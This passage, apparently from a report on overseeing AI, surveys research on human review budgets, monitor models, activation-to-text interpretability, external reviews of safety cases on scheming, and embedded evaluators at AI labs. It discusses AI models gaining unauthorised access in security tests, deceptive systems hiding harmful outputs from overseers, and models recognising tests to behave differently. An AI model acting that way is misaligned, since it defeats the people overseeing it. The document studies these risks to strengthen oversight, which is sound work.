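Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on the relationships that professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect. Banks worries that professionals will consult colleagues less when software gives them a confident answer. This is an argument rather than a finding about overseers, but it gives employers a reason to protect the time staff spend discussing difficult cases.

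Adding layers can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation may shift responsibility for a failure from the system's designers to an individual overseer. Having three layers of oversight also doesn't show that any of them reduces harm.

### Showing that oversight works before relying on it

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. It concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green's proposal centres on oversight by institutions.

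Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and present evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The care home could meet the first requirement by giving its overseers a set of rotas, some of which would harm residents, and counting how many of the harmful ones they catch. If they caught few, the home would have to change the arrangement or do without the agent.

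Testing takes time, and a result may no longer hold after the developer updates the system. Delay also does harm if the people currently making the decisions make them badly. Green's rule is therefore most reasonable when the agency compares the new arrangement with its present practice instead of with a perfect one. The rule also needs an agreed way to measure success, but Gaube and colleagues note that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into tests.

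### Budgeting human review

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much human review an AI agent needs before an organisation can rely on it to a chosen standard.

They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer. Under the procedure they evaluated, answers below a confidence threshold go to a human reviewer and the rest go through unchecked. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

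R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers that go through unchecked, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An arrangement qualified only if they could be 95% confident, given their assumption about reviewers, that its reliability was at least 76%.

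| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a reviewer | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to when it was wrong. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference. In 1,000 cases, a hospital using Sonnet 5 would pay for 296 reviews instead of 392.

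The size of the gap is less certain than the table suggests, because each system stated only a few confidence levels, which limited the possible thresholds. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate. Qwen's confidence was the better guide, yet it needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold was much stricter than the target required.

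The weakest part of the calculation is h, the share of cases that reviewers get right, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed to be 90% rather than measured. Under that assumption, no arrangement could be more than 90% reliable, and every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person to reach the 85% target. If reviewers were right only 70% of the time, Sonnet 5's estimated reliability would fall to 79.7% and GPT-5.4's to 75.0%, both below the target.

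The experiments on human judges suggest that 90% is optimistic, because reviewers get the cases the system found hardest and may see its answer first. If a more capable system is right more often than its reviewers on the cases it sends them, review makes the results worse. Reviewers also never see the system's confident mistakes, which by these figures would number about 114 in every 1,000 cases for Sonnet 5.

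### Monitor models

A monitor model is an AI system that watches another AI system and flags behaviour for review, without having to rely on the watched system's own confidence. Research on failed agents suggests that having a separate reader check their records could help. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 95 runs in which teams of AI agents failed at a task. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the underlying error.

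Wang and colleagues conclude that independent judges who read the unused evidence, together with fixed task terms and repeated checks against the facts, could have prevented most of these failures. They did not test how many failures such judges would have prevented. The AI model Claude also annotated the records, so the percentages depend on how accurate its annotations are.

Monitor models can read more than people can. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An automated first pass went through about 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person spending one minute on each of those 9.2 million would need about 77 working years. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already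 knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

An earlier, much smaller search had found only three. It had missed a whole set of transcripts, which staff discovered while collecting material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models. A monitor can't flag transcripts it isn't given, and in this case an outside organisation's involvement led staff to find the missing ones.

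Human review can still matter at the last step. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that a human reviewer stopped a harmful change during an incident in its testing of an AI model.

### Turning internal activity into text

Most monitors read what a system writes and does, but some newer tools examine its internal activity as it works. This activity consists of long lists of numbers that people can't read. Researchers can train a second model to translate those numbers into sentences about what the first model is representing.

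Such a tool, if reliable, would help the engineer who reviews security patches. The agent's summary may describe only the flaw it fixed, while its internal activity shows that it also detected that old sessions stay open. The tool would narrow the gap in information between the system and its overseer, which Christiano considered the main danger.

The translating model doesn't need to be more capable in general. Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to describe what activates individual units in a network, and it did so better than the much larger GPT-4. They could score a description by using it to predict when the unit would be active and comparing the prediction with the unit's actual activity. A sentence about a model's plans is harder to score this way, and a fluent translation can be wrong.

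In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that translation into text is proving workable and that the company is building production monitors on such tools. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It has also moved away from trying to explain its models completely, which has proved difficult.

### Who checks the monitor?

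A company can test a monitor the way airports test baggage screeners, by planting known faults and counting how many it catches. This measures how well the monitor finds the kinds of faults people have already thought of. Using a second model to check the first helps only to the extent that the two miss different faults. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes evaluations of the company's automated monitoring. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is a convenient extra check but a poor substitute for an independent review.

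Somebody also has to check the argument that connects test results to a claim of safety. Companies sometimes present this argument in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals only if it had both exceptional stealth and an understanding of its own situation. The company then argued from test results that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

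*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found when each spent about a day a week for three months on the safety case. They had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond a clarification at the start and the company's chance to comment on a draft.

Some of the problems the reviewers found were basic. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so they had to write their own definition. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant one research group or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on the model's release.

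The reviewers also challenged a central premise, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The safety case labelled its support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither. As counterexamples, they cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

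CrowdStrike is a stronger counterexample than Knight Capital, whose loss was below the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Both events were accidents, while the safety case concerned deliberate action by a model. Still, CrowdStrike shows that one change can do enormous damage when ordinary checks fail.

To find these gaps, the reviewers needed an understanding of how safety arguments work and about four months of combined working time, but they did not need to match Gemini at anything. However, they could not establish from a published paper how Google DeepMind actually used and monitored the model.

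### Outsiders with inside access

METR has had more access at Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed, on METR's behalf, the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. That reason will weaken as the models improve. The reviewers gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

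The reviewers had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report. These made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did, which readers of the public report could not have known.

Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went deeper but could show the public less of its evidence. The evaluators saw extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how far they depended on redacted material. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic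 risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that outside assessors would work inside the company, and OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving a METR team the kind of access an employee has. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people. OpenAI (2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

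| Arrangement | What the assessors can see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Extensive private data | Redacted most of the most informative evidence |
| METR team inside Anthropic | Access like an employee's | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
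| Four assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Assessors' independence matters a great deal because the public has to trust their judgement wherever it can't see their evidence. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. It is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledges there that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. The Gujarat experiment suggests that who chooses and pays the evaluators could affect what they report.

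*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline an audit. A month after Gyges wrote this, Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's reports, which partly answers the complaint. But Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

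Independent assessors with secure legal powers would still lack agreed methods. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. METR's staff still have to work out what evidence would show that a model is safe, whereas an accountant can check a company's accounts against written rules.

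## Should people keep the final say where AI judges better?

Even a hospital with good auditors and monitor models has to decide whether its doctors may overrule an AI system that diagnoses better than they do. A doctor who can overrule it will correct some of its mistakes, but she will also replace some right answers with wrong ones. Experiments suggest that doctors often introduce more errors this way than they correct.

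*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the arrangements studied, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

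That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One team of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | People deciding with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
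| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The experiments used older systems and their results varied widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. But AI has overtaken people at many more tasks since 2023, so the discouraging result for tasks where AI does better is now more relevant.

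Medicine may be a field where AI judges better than people. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study of a diagnostic system. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard simulated cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

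In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticised an earlier version of the study because it denied physicians textbooks and help from colleagues. The newer figures address the first complaint, since references helped physicians but left a large gap. The physicians still worked alone, and the study did not follow real patients or test what happens when a physician can overrule the system.

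People may also improve on AI's diagnoses without having a veto. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two made different mistakes. Those groups pooled everyone's judgement, whereas a veto lets one person overrule the others whenever she disagrees.

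### When overriding helps

Suppose a system errs at rate e. Its overseer overrides a share h of the errors and fixes a share c of those she overrides. She also wrongly overrides a share f of the correct outputs, and each time spoils a right answer. She therefore corrects e·h·c of all outputs and spoils (1 − e)·f of them, so her veto improves accuracy only if

e·h·c > (1 − e)·f.

Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and she overrides 25 of those errors, fixing 15. If she also overrides more than 15 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 1.6%, accuracy would be higher without her veto. The reviewer in the earlier signal-detection example, who wrongly flagged 5% of good outputs, would be well over that limit if she overrode everything she flagged.

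The Microsoft system was wrong in 17% of the hard cases, which leaves more room for a doctor to help. If she overrode half of its errors and found the right diagnosis in 36% of those, she could override up to 3.7% of its correct diagnoses without lowering overall accuracy. The true limit is probably lower, because the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be harder than average for her too.

So far a missed error and a wrong override count equally. If fixing an error prevents r times as much harm as a wrong override causes, the condition becomes r·e·h·c > (1 − e)·f. With h and c as before, these are the highest rates of wrong overrides at which the veto still does more good than harm:

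| System's error rate | Equal harms | Missed error 10 times worse | Wrong override 10 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% | 75% | 0.75% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 16% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 3% | 0.03% |

A human veto is well suited to an agent that asks permission to delete a company's records, because wrongly refusing only delays the work by an hour, while the deletion may be permanent. Refusing is also enough to prevent the harm, so c is 1. But a veto can be dangerous for a patient with sepsis, who may die if a doctor wrongly cancels treatment.

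The calculation changes again if the system is deliberately deceptive, because it can save its harmful outputs for cases where the overseer is unlikely to notice. If h falls from 50% to 2%, she fixes fewer than one of the 50 errors, and with equal harms her veto does more harm than good if she overrides more than 0.06% of correct outputs. The veto may still be worth keeping, because a deceptive system may be working towards something far worse than an ordinary mistake, and the 5% error rate may come from tests on which it behaved well on purpose.

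Reviewing outputs one at a time gives little protection against an AI system that judges better than its reviewers. People would need to be able to shut the system down, and they would need evidence that they should from another source, such as a monitor model. A hospital can stop letting doctors overrule individual diagnoses and still keep the power to switch the system off, provided its doctors can diagnose patients without it.

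### Keeping people in command

Some people think humans should keep a veto even where it makes decisions less accurate. They hold that anyone who makes decisions with power over others must be a person who can answer for them, as Pope Leo XIV argues, and must get their authority from the people those decisions bind, as Locke argued about legislators. A well-informed voter may not cast his neighbour's ballot, even if he would choose better. By the same reasoning, predicting reoffending better than judges do doesn't give an AI system the right to sentence people.

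This position requires people to understand a decision well enough to take responsibility for it, but not to be more accurate than AI. Critics object that a person who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones is only a figurehead and can't be responsible for harms she had no way of knowing about. When she wrongly overrides the AI, other people suffer.

Defenders can reply that people can stay in command without ruling on every case. A legislature can decide which mistakes are worse, give people a right of appeal to a human being, and withdraw the system. This is a good answer for courts and public benefits, where people disagree about the right outcome. It is a weaker defense of a doctor's veto over an AI's reading of a brain scan, since the patient mainly wants to know whether there is a bleed. In medicine, arguments about who has the authority to decide support the patient's right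 to refuse treatment, as with the singer who would rather keep his voice. They give the doctor no special claim to overrule the system's diagnosis, which a patient might reasonably prefer to trust.

### Using AI only where people can check it

A second group would let AI do any work that people can verify and keep it out of the rest. In the strict version that Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developers would supply a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification. People would not have to trust the AI, however capable it was. Baum and colleagues are less strict, but they too would postpone high-risk agents until the technology supports proper oversight.

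The approach assumes that people can say what result would be acceptable and can recognise which tasks they can check. The first assumption can easily fail. For example, nobody may think to include expired sessions in the requirements for a security patch.

Its critics mostly object that people would have to forgo AI's help with long-term strategy, education policy and much else that they can't verify, while competitors who accepted that help pulled ahead. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, argues in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that refusing to defer to AI will become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" as systems improve.

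Supporters can answer that the range of checkable work can grow. AI already writes formal proofs that separate software can check, and debate may let a judge check more tasks. A law could also stop competitors from gaining by ignoring the limit. But that law would have to cover every serious developer, and checking methods would have to keep up with the systems' abilities. Both would be easier if AI advanced more slowly.

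### Slowing down until oversight catches up

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside companies. The legislation would also pace the most advanced AI and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.

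Amodei opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Others want such a stop. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity, and call for an international halt. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car.

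Supporters of pacing assume that people mainly lack time. The evidence on training supports this only in part. A year is long enough to build better tests, monitors and inspection regimes, but it would do little to help an individual overseer follow an argument beyond her knowledge. A slowdown therefore has to produce new tools and institutions to justify the harm from delay, which could be great. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, people will die because of the delay. People who want a full halt are more pessimistic about human capacity, and think oversight may need decades to catch up, if it ever does.

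Sceptics doubt both the motives behind pacing and its chances of success. Scientific American noted that an earlier Anthropic call for a pause came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public, and quoted a prediction that Elon Musk "would never slow down". Musk has since responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but that does not commit him to slowing down. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asks why the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning that race. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful building will turn out well.

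A binding law would partly answer the first two critics, because it would apply to Anthropic whatever its motives. Amodei also wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz's complaint is harder to answer. If AI can't be built safely with foreseeable methods, pacing only postpones the disaster, and the argument about authoritarian states is much weaker, since whoever won the race would lose control too. Advocates of a halt also assume, without proof, that governments can enforce one everywhere for as long as it takes.

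### Handing decisions to AI that has earned trust

Supporters of the last position accept that people will eventually be unable to check the most important work, and look for AI systems that can be trusted to do it. Redwood Research uses "deference" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, handling other dangers and making strategic decisions. It doesn't recommend this as a first choice, and writes in its post that deferring in a rush would carry huge risks and that gaining more time would be far better.

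If people do hand over the final say, the Redwood post proposes starting with systems roughly as capable as top human experts, because smarter ones would be harder to align and oversee. Those systems would work on making the next generation more trustworthy and wiser, and that generation would do the same for its successors. The first systems would therefore only need to be good enough for each generation to improve on the last. The author is fairly confident that something like this process is possible but unsure how easy it is to start. Given a good start and about a month's lead over rivals, the author tentatively estimates a more than 90% chance that the systems would manage the risks.

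People who deferred to AI systems would still decide how the world should be governed in the long run, and the systems would have to accept correction and shutdown through an official process. People could also defer on some tasks and not others. A more gradual approach would limit AI systems to the tasks people gave them and use other AI systems to help supervise work that people couldn't judge.

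All this assumes people can choose a trustworthy worker even though they can't check the work, and they may choose wrongly. If the first systems are subtly untrustworthy, their successors may inherit the fault, and people may no longer be able to take back control. The 90% estimate also leaves out much of the danger, because the post assumes somebody has already made sure the first systems aren't scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own).

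A related objection is that even AI safety experts disagree so deeply that nobody could tell whether a system's judgement was sound. Redwood Research replies that human researchers would face the same disagreements if they kept the work. That is a fair point against leaving everything to today's experts, but people can argue with those experts and replace them at human speed. The case for deferring to AI is strongest if rivals are about to deploy something worse, and much weaker if governments can secure a few more years.

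### Can people establish trust in work they can't check?

The choice between these positions depends largely on whether people can establish that a system is trustworthy when they can't check its work. If they can, limiting AI to checkable tasks wastes much of its value. Otherwise, deferring to it is risky however carefully people prepare. Only the argument from legitimacy is partly independent of this question, because it justifies leaving some decisions to people even if a system has proved trustworthy.

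People can establish trust in a system without following its reasoning when they can see the results, as with AlphaZero's wins or a diagnosis that a biopsy later confirms. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system gets 300 randomly chosen cases right in a row. If its failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be only 4.9% (0.99³⁰⁰), so the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

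But that confidence extends only to cases like the ones tested. However many of a system's diagnoses are confirmed, people can't tell from them how well it would plan a country's schools for the next 20 years, or whether it would look after human interests while designing its own successor. For those tasks, people have to assume that good judgement and good intentions carry over from the work they could check.

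Redwood Research acknowledges this difficulty. Its tests would have to cover tasks that people could not have checked and predict behaviour at a scale too large to try even once. One suggestion is to find out what a system's way of reasoning would have predicted from limited information in situations where the outcome is known, and hope that the results transfer. Redwood expects such tests to help developers improve their systems but not to provide high assurance, and it expects the work to be messy if developers have only a few months for it.

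A system that recognises tests could pass them all and behave differently afterwards. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text might expose this if they become reliable. Developers would first have to show that the tools detect deception in systems built to deceive. They would then have to assume that the tools would also detect it in a more capable system that had learned to deceive by itself.
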